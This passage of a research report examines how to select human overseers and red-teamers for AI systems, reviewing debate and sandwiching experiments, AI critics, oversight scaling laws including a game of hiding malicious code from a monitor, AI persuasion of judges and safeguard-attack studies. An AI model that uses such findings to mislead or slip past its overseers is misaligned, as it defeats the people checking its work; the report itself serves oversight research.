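The expert finds a smaller share of the hardest errors than the intermediate finds of the moderately hard ones. Yet her lead over the novice grows from about twice as many errors to 24 times as many. If the medical researchers are right that skill at the task protects people, roughly the same thing will happen as models improve. Everyone will catch a smaller share of errors, but the most skilled people available will still be the best choice.

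The effect Horowitz and Kahn propose could make the fall steeper. Their curve concerns knowledge of AI, but if it also applied to skill relative to the system, a developer who kept the same experts for several years might find them trusting the system too much as it overtook them. Knowledge of AI can also go out of date. Someone who learned to spot a chatbot by its invented references may take a list of real ones as proof that a newer model is reliable.

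Human factors researchers would expect people to check less often as failures become rarer, whatever their skill. If so, changing the work so that people keep checking would help more than hiring better overseers. The best overseers' performance might also drop the most when they check less.

### Sandwiching

Researchers can study the problem before models surpass every expert. In "sandwiching", which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, they choose a task at which a model is better than most people but worse than specialists. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), by Bowman and colleagues, sets out the procedure. Non-experts try to make the model do the task reliably, without help from experts or anything experts have written. Experts judge how well the non-experts did only at the end of each round. For example, people with no medical training might try to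 get a model to give only sound medical advice, without asking a clinician or consulting the medical literature.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the method to people who want software but can't write it. It explains that the measure of success is the gap between results under non-expert and expert supervision. Adding a middle group, such as medical students in the medical example, would show whether a little knowledge narrows or widens that gap.

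Sandwiching works only while some people are still better than the model, and even their judgments can be an unreliable standard. In two of the *FindTheFlaws* datasets, experts sometimes disagreed about where an argument went wrong, even though they knew both the right answer and the flawed one.

### People judging debates

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having AI systems debate each other before a human judge. The method relies on lies being harder to defend than to expose. A judge who would never have found a flaw herself may recognise it when the opposing system points it out.

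*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea with human debaters and questions about science fiction stories. Two debaters who had read the story argued before a judge who had not, one for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. Both could show the judge short quotations that the software confirmed were genuine. The researchers compared this with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time.

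The same 19 people served as judges and debaters. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years, so the judges were not typical members of the public. They chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, they chose it in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving the judges, who did better when it argued for the wrong answer than when it argued for the right one.

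Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also hid the stories from judges but used only AI debaters, choosing the most persuasive of 16 attempts at each argument. They recruited 30 judges through a platform for data workers and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions. These judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, close to the 89% that people score on similar questions when they can read the story. Letting judges ask questions during the debate made no difference.

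Neither experiment is much of a test of subject expertise, because none of the judges had any. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) objects that hiding the text creates an artificial barrier. Anyone who can read can use a genuine quotation to settle a question about a story, but an overseer checking a diagnosis may have all the evidence and still not understand it.

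In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave the debaters no hidden text, so their only advantage over the judges was that they knew more. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known technologies, such as "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The judges were non-experts recruited online, and about half started with a mistaken belief about the topic.

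| Debaters | Accuracy without help | After debate | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | About 50% | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | About 50% | 78% | 80% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 88% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Carro and colleagues) | 41% before debate, 51% before consultancy | 58% | 49% |

Debate still helped judges in the last experiment, but they did only a little better than guessing. Pooling several people's verdicts, and giving more weight to confident ones, raised accuracy from 46% to 65%. The judges' mistaken beliefs probably contributed to the lower scores, so the absence of a hidden text may not be the only cause.

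All of this evidence comes from experiments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that there is no documented case of a leading developer using such methods in production.

### Are some people better judges?

Judges in the experiment by Michael and colleagues varied a good deal in accuracy. The top half were right in at least 90% of the debates between people, and the best two made no mistakes in a combined 36 debates. Some of this was probably luck. The 154 debates averaged about eight per judge, and a judge with a true accuracy of 84% has a one in four chance of getting eight right in a row.

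The researchers found that judges had overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater in 38% of the debates they got wrong, and had stopped after a single round in 25%. An attentive person could avoid both mistakes without knowing any more about the subject. This fits the human factors view that people often fail because they don't check.

The clearest evidence that more capable judges do better comes from AI models. Khan and colleagues had several models judge the same debates, and GPT-4 Turbo was more accurate than the weaker ones regardless of who was debating. But models don't get bored as people do, so the result is better evidence of how well a judge can recognise a good argument than of how often a person would look for one.

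Sound background knowledge may help people make use of a debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), by Rahman and colleagues, grouped human judges by their existing beliefs about COVID-19. Among those who accepted the scientific consensus, debate raised accuracy on factual claims from 64.2% to 71.1%, while consultancy, which presents a one-sided argument, lowered it from 63.4% to 55.9%. Debate's advantage over consultancy was larger for this group than for sceptics, but their knowledge did not prevent consultancy from making them less accurate.

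One recent experiment offers slight evidence that moderately skilled people are the most easily misled. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read an AI-written debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as padding its case or filling it with jargon. On average, the manipulation moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using it, which was wrong about half the time.

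The participants rated their experience of judging debates, taking part in debates and reading detective stories, and their familiarity with the trick they faced. None of these consistently protected them from being manipulated. People with moderate experience of judging debates sided with the manipulator more often than people with little or a lot.

This pattern fits Horowitz and Kahn's theory, and the task is much closer to AI oversight than identifying aircraft is, but the evidence is weak. The result was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.077), and it came from a squared term, which cannot establish a reversal. If the researchers looked for a curve in all four kinds of experience, chance would produce at least one this pronounced about 27% of the time. Siding with the manipulator was not always a mistake, and accuracy did not rise with any kind of experience. People who knew detective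 stories well were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who did not.

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) describes how five annotators with advanced degrees assessed AI-written research reports at two levels of familiarity with the subject. Four first judged reports on questions in or near their field. All five then judged reports on questions they had written themselves about topics they knew intimately. The researchers later showed the annotators cases where an AI judge had disagreed with them about which passages were relevant.

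The annotators insisted on their own answer about 15–17% of the time, both on their own topics and on less familiar ones. But they switched to the AI's answer more often on the less familiar questions, and were more likely to call the disagreement a matter of opinion on their own topics. This fits the idea that specialists are easier to sway just outside their specialty, though five people are too few to establish it, and none was a novice.

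### Telling a real criticism from an invented one

An overseer who can't find an error may still be able to confirm one that an AI critic has found. OpenAI trained a language model, CriticGPT, to point out faults in computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that such critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked as flawless.

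However, the critics sometimes invented bugs. Contractors who worked with a critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic did alone, which was more than contractors caught by themselves. They also reported fewer invented bugs than the critic alone, so they must have rejected some of the false criticisms while keeping most of the true ones.

These contractors could read code. A programmer can test a criticism by running the program on the input that supposedly breaks it, but someone who can't program can only judge whether the criticism sounds right. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) argues from experiments with people and models that judging a criticism is easier than writing one, and that judging a criticism of a criticism is easier still. An overseer can therefore be less skilled, but still needs some skill.

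Suppose a critic reviews 50 faulty programs and 50 sound ones. It reports a real bug in 40 of the faulty programs and an invented bug in 20 of the sound ones. A novice accepts every criticism. An intermediate rejects the criticisms she can't follow, so she accepts half of the real ones and a fifth of the invented ones. An expert tests each criticism and judges 90% of them correctly.

| | Catch rate | False alarm rate | *d′* |
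|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 80% | 40% | 1.1 |
| Intermediate | 40% | 8% | 1.2 |
| Expert | 72% | 4% | 2.3 |

The novice has the highest catch rate and the intermediate has the lowest, but the developer could get the novice's result from the critic alone. An employer who counted only the bugs caught would hire the novice. To see the expert's value, the employer would have to plant invented criticisms among the real ones and count how many each person accepts.

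The way an AI presents its view also affects how much people defer to it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warned that a rater "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found a similar problem in a fact-checking task, where raters who saw the AI's verdict, evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. Raters who saw a debate, or only search results, did about as well as unaided raters whether the AI was right or wrong, possibly because they ignored the help.

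Specialists can find fault with AI criticism. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Their comments described weaknesses of the AI reviewers 260 times, in 16 categories, and strengths 132 times, in six. It is unclear how much of this a graduate student or a scientist from another field would have noticed. Giving all three groups the same mix of sound and deliberately flawed criticisms would answer that directly.

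The answer will matter more as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier work by Saunders and colleagues in which larger models were better critics and also wrote answers that were harder to criticise. People would then rely on AI critics most when they are least able to check the critics' work.

### What skill-gap curves say about people

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Engels and colleagues, models oversight as a contest between an overseer, called the Guard, and a system trying to get past it, called the Houdini. Language models played both roles in four games: debate, a war game, Mafia (a party game of hidden identities), and Backdoor Code, which involved hiding malicious code in a program.

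Each side has an Elo rating for the game, which depends on its general ability. Between a floor and a ceiling, the relationship is roughly a straight line:

$$G = a_G + m_G\,x_G \qquad\qquad H = a_H + m_H\,x_H$$

Here *x* is general ability, *m* is how much that ability helps in the game, and *a* reflects any built-in advantage. The Guard's chance of winning depends on the difference between the two ratings:

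$$P(\text{Guard wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(H - G)/400}}$$

How much each player's ability mattered varied a lot between games. In debate, abler Guards did better, and the Houdini's ability hardly mattered. The reverse was true in Backdoor Code, where abler Houdinis did much better.

The slope affects how much a more skilled overseer helps. Suppose the two sides are evenly matched, and the developer then replaces the Guard with one whose general ability is 400 points higher. With a slope of 1, the Guard's chance of winning rises from 50% to 91%, but with a slope of 0.1 it rises only to 56%. If people followed the same pattern, a developer could gain a lot by hiring better judges for debates, but very little by hiring better reviewers to look for deliberately hidden code.

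Slopes also determine how fast an overseer falls behind. If the Guard stays the same and the Houdini gains 400 points, the Guard's chance of winning falls from 50% to 9% if the Houdini slope is 1, but only to 44% if it is 0.1. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate had the highest success rate of the four games at a given gap in ability, but success fell in every game as the overseen system grew stronger.

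The curves can't show whether people of middling skill do worst. They describe language models, whose general ability differs from a radiologist's skill with scans or a cadet's knowledge of AI. A model playing the Guard also doesn't grow complacent after months of watching a reliable system. Finally, each curve was fitted as a straight line between a floor and a ceiling, which would have hidden any dip in the middle.

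### Does skill at argument protect an overseer?

Hiring overseers who are good at arguing may not stop an AI from talking them into accepting a mistake. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, to change people's minds about British policy questions in text conversations. The debaters chose the issues, prepared in advance and could earn large bonuses, but AI systems moved people's opinions 4.6 percentage points further. When 43 of the debaters trained against the AI and tried again, it still beat them by 4.1 points.

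This shows that champions are less persuasive than AI, but it doesn't show how easily champions are persuaded. Arguing well might help people spot bad arguments, or it might make them better at finding reasons for conclusions they have already accepted. The closest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who found that participants with more experience of taking part in debates were no more accurate. Most of the judges in the experiment by Michael and colleagues were competitive debaters and did well, but the experiment had no comparison group of non-debaters.

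The people being persuaded are more informative about overseers. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. Subject knowledge therefore seems to offer some protection against the AI's extra persuasiveness, though the study measured changes of opinion, which need not be errors.

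People were very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly people felt the persuader had "lied or made things up". Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. An overseer who relies on a general sense of whether an AI is being honest is unlikely to do much better.

The AI's advantage seems to have come largely from how much information it gave. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, in replies averaging 294 words. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of a human debater, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Making an AI present its case briefly and slowly might therefore improve oversight more than choosing an overseer who has won debating competitions, and it would leave fewer claims to check.

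### Checking the statement instead of the proof

A computer can check some claims. A mathematician or an AI writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program confirms that each step follows from the ones before. A persuasive style doesn't affect the result, and people can know that the proof is valid without following the argument.

A person still has to confirm that the theorem covers everything the program is supposed to do. Suppose an AI proves that its sorting program always returns a list in order. A program that always returned an empty list would satisfy the same theorem, because the theorem doesn't require the output to contain everything in the input. A novice might accept the proof because it passed the computer's check. Someone who knows what sorting is for could notice the missing requirement without understanding the proof.

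The same problem arises in advanced mathematics. Liu and colleagues mention OpenAI's 2026 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, as an example of what AI can now do. The equations can describe a fluid with or without an outside force acting on it, and a proof about one case may not settle the other. An overseer has to know enough to tell which case the formal statement describes and to check that its definitions match the equations physicists use.

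Formal proof therefore reduces how much work experts must do more than how expert they must be. A statement may be only a page long even when its proof runs to thousands of lines, so a developer could have several specialists read the statement closely. But formal proof works only for claims that someone can state precisely. Liu and colleagues point out that evaluating a scientific explanation or a new hypothesis often takes more than checking a final answer. The same is true of the business decisions in *EuroExec*.

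## Choosing red-teamers, who look for faults on purpose

Raters and reviewers judge the output an AI system gives them, and most of it is usually acceptable. Red-teamers have to cause failures themselves. They expect the system to fail, so over-trust should be less of a problem for them.

In the earlier model, a reviewer's catch rate was *c* × *d*, the chance of checking an output times the chance that a check reveals the error. A red-teamer also has to draw the fault out of the system:

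$$\text{share of faults found} = s \times c \times d$$

Here *s* is the chance that the person makes a given fault appear. Someone trying to make a system fail will look closely at nearly everything it produces, so *c* should be close to 1 whatever they think of AI. If Horowitz and Kahn are right that a little knowledge makes people check less, red-teaming should remove most of the resulting dip. Red-teamers could still differ a lot in *s*, which depends on a skill that reviewers don't need.

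Teams also work differently. When raters vote, ten people who miss an error outvote the one who sees it. In red-teaming one finder is enough. If each of *n* people independently has a chance *p* of finding a fault, the chance that at least one of them does is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each person has a 10% chance of finding a fault, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 people will find it.

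### Where over-trust comes back

Red-teamers still have to recognise a fault when they see one. Suppose a chatbot gives a fluent technical answer to a question about a dangerous chemical. A tester who can't follow the chemistry may assume the answer would work and report a danger that doesn't exist. The same trust may also make her miss a real danger, if she takes harmful medical advice for good advice and reports nothing.

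Specialists are the obvious people to judge chatbots' answers to medical questions. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), a physician-led team assessed 888 answers from four chatbots then in public use. Depending on the chatbot, 5% to 13% of answers were unsafe, and 22% to 43% had some kind of problem. A lay tester could easily have missed some of these faults, because unsafe advice can be well written.

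Even specialists have expertise only in particular fields. For the Claude Mythos Preview system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model), Anthropic asked more than a dozen experts in biology and biosecurity how much the model would help someone who wanted to cause a catastrophe. Several independently concluded that it helps most in the areas the user knows least about. One warned that this might be partly an illusion, because people find it hard to recognise errors outside their own field. The experts also found that the model presented speculation as confidently as established procedure, which removes a cue non-specialists might use to spot errors.

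Red-teamers can also trust a system too much and give up too soon. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of attempts in one automated test, up from 96.23%, so an attacker would succeed about once in 480 tries instead of once in 27. A person working by hand could go for days without a success and decide there was nothing to find, for much the same reason that pilots stop watching a reliable instrument.

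### How much crowd workers differ

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 American crowd workers to make Anthropic's early chatbots misbehave. Each worker held short conversations with a randomly chosen model, picked the more harmful of two replies after every turn, and at the end rated their own success from 0 to 4. They made 38,961 attempts and considered about 35% of them successful.

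About 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the attempts. To separate skill from volume, the researchers estimated each worker's effectiveness, adjusting for the model they tested and how harmful their aims were. Only some workers were particularly effective.

Nobody knows why *s* varies between people. The researchers collected the data anonymously, so they could not connect people's results with their age or education, and they did not know who had expertise in what. The study is good evidence that the variation exists, but it does not show that expertise explains it.

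Ganguli and colleagues' measure of effectiveness could also have hidden some of the value of expertise. They used a reward model to score conversations, and they trained it on the workers' own choices of the more harmful reply. If most workers could not tell a dangerous technical answer from a useless one, the reward model would not have learned to either. The researchers were unsure whether the workers knew enough to judge answers about weapons or drugs.

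People also disagreed about what counted as a success. Three reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations and rated them on the same scale. Agreement among the reviewers and the original worker was 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no. An employer who chose red-teamers by how many successes they reported would partly be choosing people with low standards for what counts as a success.

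The crowd workers also missed kinds of failure that Anthropic's own staff found. Although the models had learned from some computer code, none of the attempts the researchers saw involved writing any. Some workers sent in many near-identical attempts, which made sense because their pay depended on how many conversations they finished.

### Matching people to the subject

In *STAR* (2024), Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether the right background helps people find faults, judge them, or both. 225 red-teamers held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot, trying to make it break a particular rule, and 286 annotators judged whether it had. Many people did both jobs, but never on the same conversation. For the rules on hate speech and stereotypes about groups defined by race and gender, the researchers planned for members of the targeted group to make half of the attacks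 and for outsiders to make the rest. Both members and outsiders also judged the results.

| | Members of the group | Outsiders | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teamers who got the chatbot to break the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Red-teamers who got it to break any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |
| Annotators who saw a breach of the hate speech rule | 50% | 41% | <0.01 |
| Annotators who saw a breach of the stereotypes rule | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |

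Belonging to the group made no significant difference to finding faults, but it did affect how people judged them. Across both rules, members saw a breach in 45% of cases and outsiders in 39%. (The paper's main text gives 30% for outsiders, which does not match its tables.)

Members saw more breaches, but without an answer key we can't tell whether they caught more errors. In terms of signal detection theory, they may simply have had a lower threshold for objecting. The reasons annotators gave suggest that the two groups were also noticing different things. Members more often objected to indirect references and to flattering stereotypes, while outsiders seemed readier to object when the chatbot let a user's offensive remark pass.

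Weidinger and colleagues argue that the people an insult targets are the most legitimate judges of it. That is reasonable for offence, because the targets' reaction is part of the harm, but it is little help in deciding who should judge a technical answer. Medical professionals and fact-checkers judged the conversations in their own fields, and no lay annotators judged the same conversations for comparison.

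Some smaller projects have recruited only people from affected groups. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 such people made 82 attempts in sessions of about 45 minutes, and 52 (63%) succeeded. That rate is high, but the *STAR* results are a reason to doubt that outsiders would have done much worse.

### How laboratories choose

Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) describe in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* how red-teamers are chosen to suit the system being tested. OpenAI's staff first decide which risks matter most, then look for outsiders who know about them. For GPT-4, the priorities included natural science, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act by itself. For DALL-E 3, which makes pictures, they included misleading images and bias. Scientists tested how well the o1 models could plan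 biology experiments.

The outsiders may be subject specialists, people with experience of attacking AI systems, academic groups or specialist companies. The paper also recommends variety in education, gender, age, location and language, and mentions public competitions, which are open to people without credentials. These criteria concern people's backgrounds rather than how many faults they have found. OpenAI screened raters for InstructGPT by their agreement with the researchers, but that would be an odd way to choose red-teamers, whose job is to find what the researchers missed.

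Ahmad and colleagues expect red-teaming, like other oversight, to require more knowledge as models improve. They say people will also have to work harder to produce a failure, which lowers *s*.

Developers have recently divided the work by type of risk. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used biologists for biological risks and two experts in defence against chemical weapons for chemical ones. Developers look more for security experience when the task is to get past a model's safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a programme that invited 405 people to attack Anthropic's safeguards. Applicants described themselves as newcomers, hobbyists or full-time hunters of software bugs, and most of those invited had done this kind of work before. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports internal and external red-teaming of the safeguards against cyberattacks.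 OpenAI likewise tested GPT-6 Astra internally and externally, partly with Gray Swan, a company that builds automated tools for attacking AI systems.

Ordinary users have a smaller part in this arrangement. They enter public competitions, and their real conversations supply test cases after release. Testers' backgrounds are more mixed across the wider field. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming projects, 38 of which used human testers. These testers ranged from crowd workers and other lay people to licensed professionals and security practitioners, and some projects did not state that testers needed expertise.

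### People and automated attackers

Automated systems can now do much of the searching for faults. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compared automated and manual attempts at the same challenges and found that automation had the higher success rate on most of them. Automation did best on tasks that called for systematic exploration, while people sometimes did better on tasks that called for a new idea. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) says that people often overlook effective inputs that look nothing like ordinary language, and that automated systems do not naturally arrive at some strategies that people have invented.

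Comparisons like these can be unfair to skilled people. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that open competitions attract everyone from experts to beginners, and that beginners and people who spam entries may account for most of the attempts. The average result is therefore a poor measure of what a good tester can do. An automated attempt also costs far less than a human one, so counting successes per attempt favours people, while counting them per dollar favours machines.

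Human experts are expensive. For *Render Before Reading* (2026), seven professional red-teamers worked a total of 144 hours for about $20,000. Of their 2,894 attempts, 386 worked on at least one model, at a cost of about $52 per success. In network security, a related field, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) reports that an AI agent compared well with professionals on a live network at a fraction of their cost, although the sample was too small for statistical tests.

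Automation is best at trying many variations, the part of the job that a crowd of lightly trained workers could also do. Developers still need people to think of new kinds of failure and to decide whether an answer is really harmful. An interviewee in *Organization Matters* (2025) thought that experts from many fields would have to supply the first examples and principles before anyone could train a good automated tool. OpenAI has worked this way, starting with red-teamers' requests to DALL-E 3 and using GPT-4 to generate a larger set from them.

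### Specialists or a varied team?

The best team is not always the one with the best individuals. Suppose a system has 50 technical faults and 50 social ones, such as insults that only some groups would recognise. Each specialist has a 30% chance of finding any technical fault and a 5% chance of finding any social one. For each lay tester the chances are 2% and 20%. On average a specialist finds 17.5 faults and a lay tester finds 11. If they all search independently, teams of ten would find:

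| Team | Technical faults | Social faults | All faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten specialists | 97% | 40% | 69% |
| Five of each | 85% | 75% | 80% |
| Ten lay testers | 18% | 89% | 54% |

Replacing half of the specialists with people who find fewer faults improves the team, because the last few specialists mostly find what the others have already found. But the result depends on treating all faults as equally serious. If each technical fault did ten times as much harm as a social one, the specialists would find faults accounting for 92% of the total harm, compared with 84% for the mixed team. This is a good argument for having specialists look for catastrophic risks and a wider range of people look for everything else, which is roughly what the laboratories describe.

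The *STAR* results complicate the case for variety, since members of the targeted group were no better than outsiders at producing failures. Detailed instructions about which rule to attack and which group to target may have given outsiders ideas they would not have had themselves. Feffer and colleagues also found that instructions matter a good deal. They gave an AI attacker 45 versions, and across 22,500 attempts, very general and very specific descriptions of the risk both led to more successes than descriptions in between. A developer may therefore cover some blind spots by rewriting the instructions instead of hiring different people, although the simulation did not test this on humans.

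Neither Ganguli and colleagues nor Weidinger and colleagues show how moderately skilled red-teamers perform, because the first group did not know their workers' expertise and the second compared members of a group with outsiders, not levels of skill. The three kinds of applicant in *Constitutional Classifiers* come closer to a scale from novice to expert. Comparing what each kind found would be informative, even though applicants classified themselves.

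The closest evidence comes from two other Anthropic tests of Claude Mythos Preview. The participants were biologists with PhD-level training but no expertise in weapons or biodefence. In one test, ten of them used the model for up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic scenario. Specialists found technical gaps in even the best plans, and cases where the model had built on a participant's unworkable idea without challenging it. In the other, 12 biologists used the model to write a difficult laboratory procedure, and their versions had an average of 4.3 critical failures out of a possible 18. They still did better than biologists who had only the internet, so relying on the model helped overall.

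These biologists missed errors that specialists would have caught, but there were no novices to compare them with, and they were asked to write plans, not to look for the model's mistakes. If intermediates have a weakness as red-teamers, it will most likely appear when they can follow a technical answer but don't know enough to see why it would fail. A developer can guard against this by having someone else judge what they find, as Weidinger and colleagues did.

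## Selecting people when the shape of the curve is unknown

Employers need overseers now, and no study has been large enough to show whether people of middling skill miss the most errors. An employer can still work out how different hiring policies would perform if the catch rate rose with skill, dipped in the middle or stayed flat. Here are three invented curves:

| Curve | Novice | Intermediate | Expert |
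|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Dipping | 35% | 20% | 60% |
| Flat | 40% | 40% | 40% |

### Four hiring policies

Suppose half of the applicants are novices, 40% are intermediates and 10% are experts. An employer could hire at random from people with a credential that intermediates and experts hold and novices lack. It could turn intermediates away and hire at random from the rest. It could give everyone a test with 25 planted errors and hire from those who catch at least 13. Or it could have a novice, an intermediate and an expert check every output independently, and reject the output if any of them objects. The policies would catch these shares of errors:

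| Policy | Rising | Dipping | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire by credentials | 44% | 28% | 40% |
| Exclude intermediates | 27% | 39% | 40% |
| Test everyone | 52% | 53% | 40% |
| Combine one of each | 81% | 79% | 78% |

Applicants picked at random would catch about 32% of errors on either of the first two curves. As with the minimum qualification for raters, selecting by credentials helps if the curve rises and does harm if it dips. Excluding intermediates does the reverse. Testing works on both curves because it finds good catchers whichever group they come from. About 85% of people with a true catch rate of 60% would pass, compared with 15% of those with a rate of 40%. If the curve is flat and everyone is equally good, passing is luck and the employer has wasted the cost of the test.

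The mixed team does well on every curve, but it uses three people per output. Three people hired by credentials would catch 82%, 63% and 78% of errors on the three curves, and three who had passed the test would catch 89%, 90% and 78%. Most of the team's advantage comes from its size, and its mixture of skills mainly protects the employer against the effects of guessing the curve wrongly.

People with the same credentials can differ widely in performance. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. Six counted as experienced because they had done more than 1,000 of these examinations. Before any of the doctors used AI in the study, the lowest-scoring of these six found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 11.6% of examinations, and the highest-scoring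 in 37.3%. All seven less experienced doctors found such polyps more often than the two lowest-scoring experienced ones. The doctors saw different patients, which probably explains some of the spread, but an employer who looked only at the number of past examinations would have treated the six as equals.

### Three novices or one expert

If reviewers judge independently and any of them can reject an output, one finder is enough, as in red-teaming. On the rising curve, the chance that three novices all miss an error is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, so together they catch 49%. On the other two curves they beat an expert, as the middle column shows:

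| Curve | One expert | Three independent novices | Three novices with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 60% | 49% | 39% |
| Dipping | 60% | 73% | 49% |
| Flat | 40% | 78% | 50% |

However, a group in which anyone can object also raises more false alarms. If each person wrongly rejects 10% of correct outputs, three people together reject 27%. On the dipping curve, if 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, the three novices would catch 36 errors and reject 257 correct outputs, while the expert would catch 30 and reject 95. The novices would therefore catch six more errors but raise 162 more false alarms.

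The expert could also catch more errors by objecting more readily. According to the signal detection formulas, if she rejected 27% of correct outputs, she would catch about 82% of errors, more than the three novices catch together on either the rising or the dipping curve. On the flat curve, where everyone is equally skilled, the same change would bring one person only to 66%, compared with the group's 78%, because extra reviewers add information as well as making the group more likely to object.

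An employer could instead have novices check every output and an expert review only the ones they reject. On the dipping curve, the expert would see about 294 outputs instead of 1,000. If she judged 90% of those correctly, the team would catch 33 errors and reject only 26 correct outputs, better on both counts than the expert working alone. On the rising curve, the team would catch only 22 errors, because the expert would never see the ones the novices missed.

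The last column of the table assumes that half of the errors are invisible to every novice, perhaps because spotting them takes training that novices lack. Each novice's overall catch rate is the same as before, so on the dipping curve each catches 70% of the visible half and none of the rest. Three novices catch 49% of all errors, and no number of novices could catch more than 50%. Adding novices would still increase false alarms, and ten would reject 65% of correct outputs. Replacing one of the three novices with an expert who lacks the blind spot would raise the team's catch rate from 49% to 78%.

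Test results can show whether raters share a blind spot. If three novices each miss 65% of planted errors and miss them independently, all three should miss the same error about 27% of the time. If they all miss the same error about half the time, they probably have the same gap in their knowledge, and the employer should add a different kind of person.

### Running a seeded-error test

A test has to include correct outputs as well as planted errors so that the employer can calculate each person's sensitivity (*d′*) and threshold for objecting. The employer should generally hire for sensitivity, because someone who objects too rarely may improve once they know how common and how serious errors are, but someone who can't tell good outputs from bad ones needs more knowledge.

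The planted errors should resemble the system's real mistakes. For the emissions tables that Beck and colleagues used, a test of garbled numbers would select attentive people who may know no accounting. Errors that reached customers or colleagues before anyone noticed them make good test items. The test would still leave out errors that nobody has found, so people will probably do somewhat worse on the job than on the test.

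The number of planted errors determines how precise the result is. For a person with catch rate *p* who judges *n* planted errors, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Someone who catches half of 25 planted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%, a margin of about 20 percentage points either way. With 100 planted errors and the same catch rate, the margin falls to about 10 points. Comparing two candidates is harder, because even with 100 errors each, a gap of less than about 14 points could easily be due to chance.

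Estimates of *d′* from short tests are also imprecise. For someone who catches half of the errors and rejects 10% of correct outputs, a test with 25 errors and 25 correct outputs gives a margin of error of about 0.8, as large as the gap between the invented intermediates and experts in the first section. With 100 of each, the margin is about 0.4. A longer test also improves hiring. On the rising curve, raising the number of planted errors from 25 to 100 and the pass mark from 13 to 51 would lift the new hires' average catch rate from 52% to 59%.

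Published experiments are often too short to score individuals. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, showed 623 members of the public 12 photographs of moles and melanomas with advice from an AI, which was wrong on two of them. With so many participants, two errors per person are enough to measure a group's average catch rate, but each individual can only score 0%, 50% or 100%.

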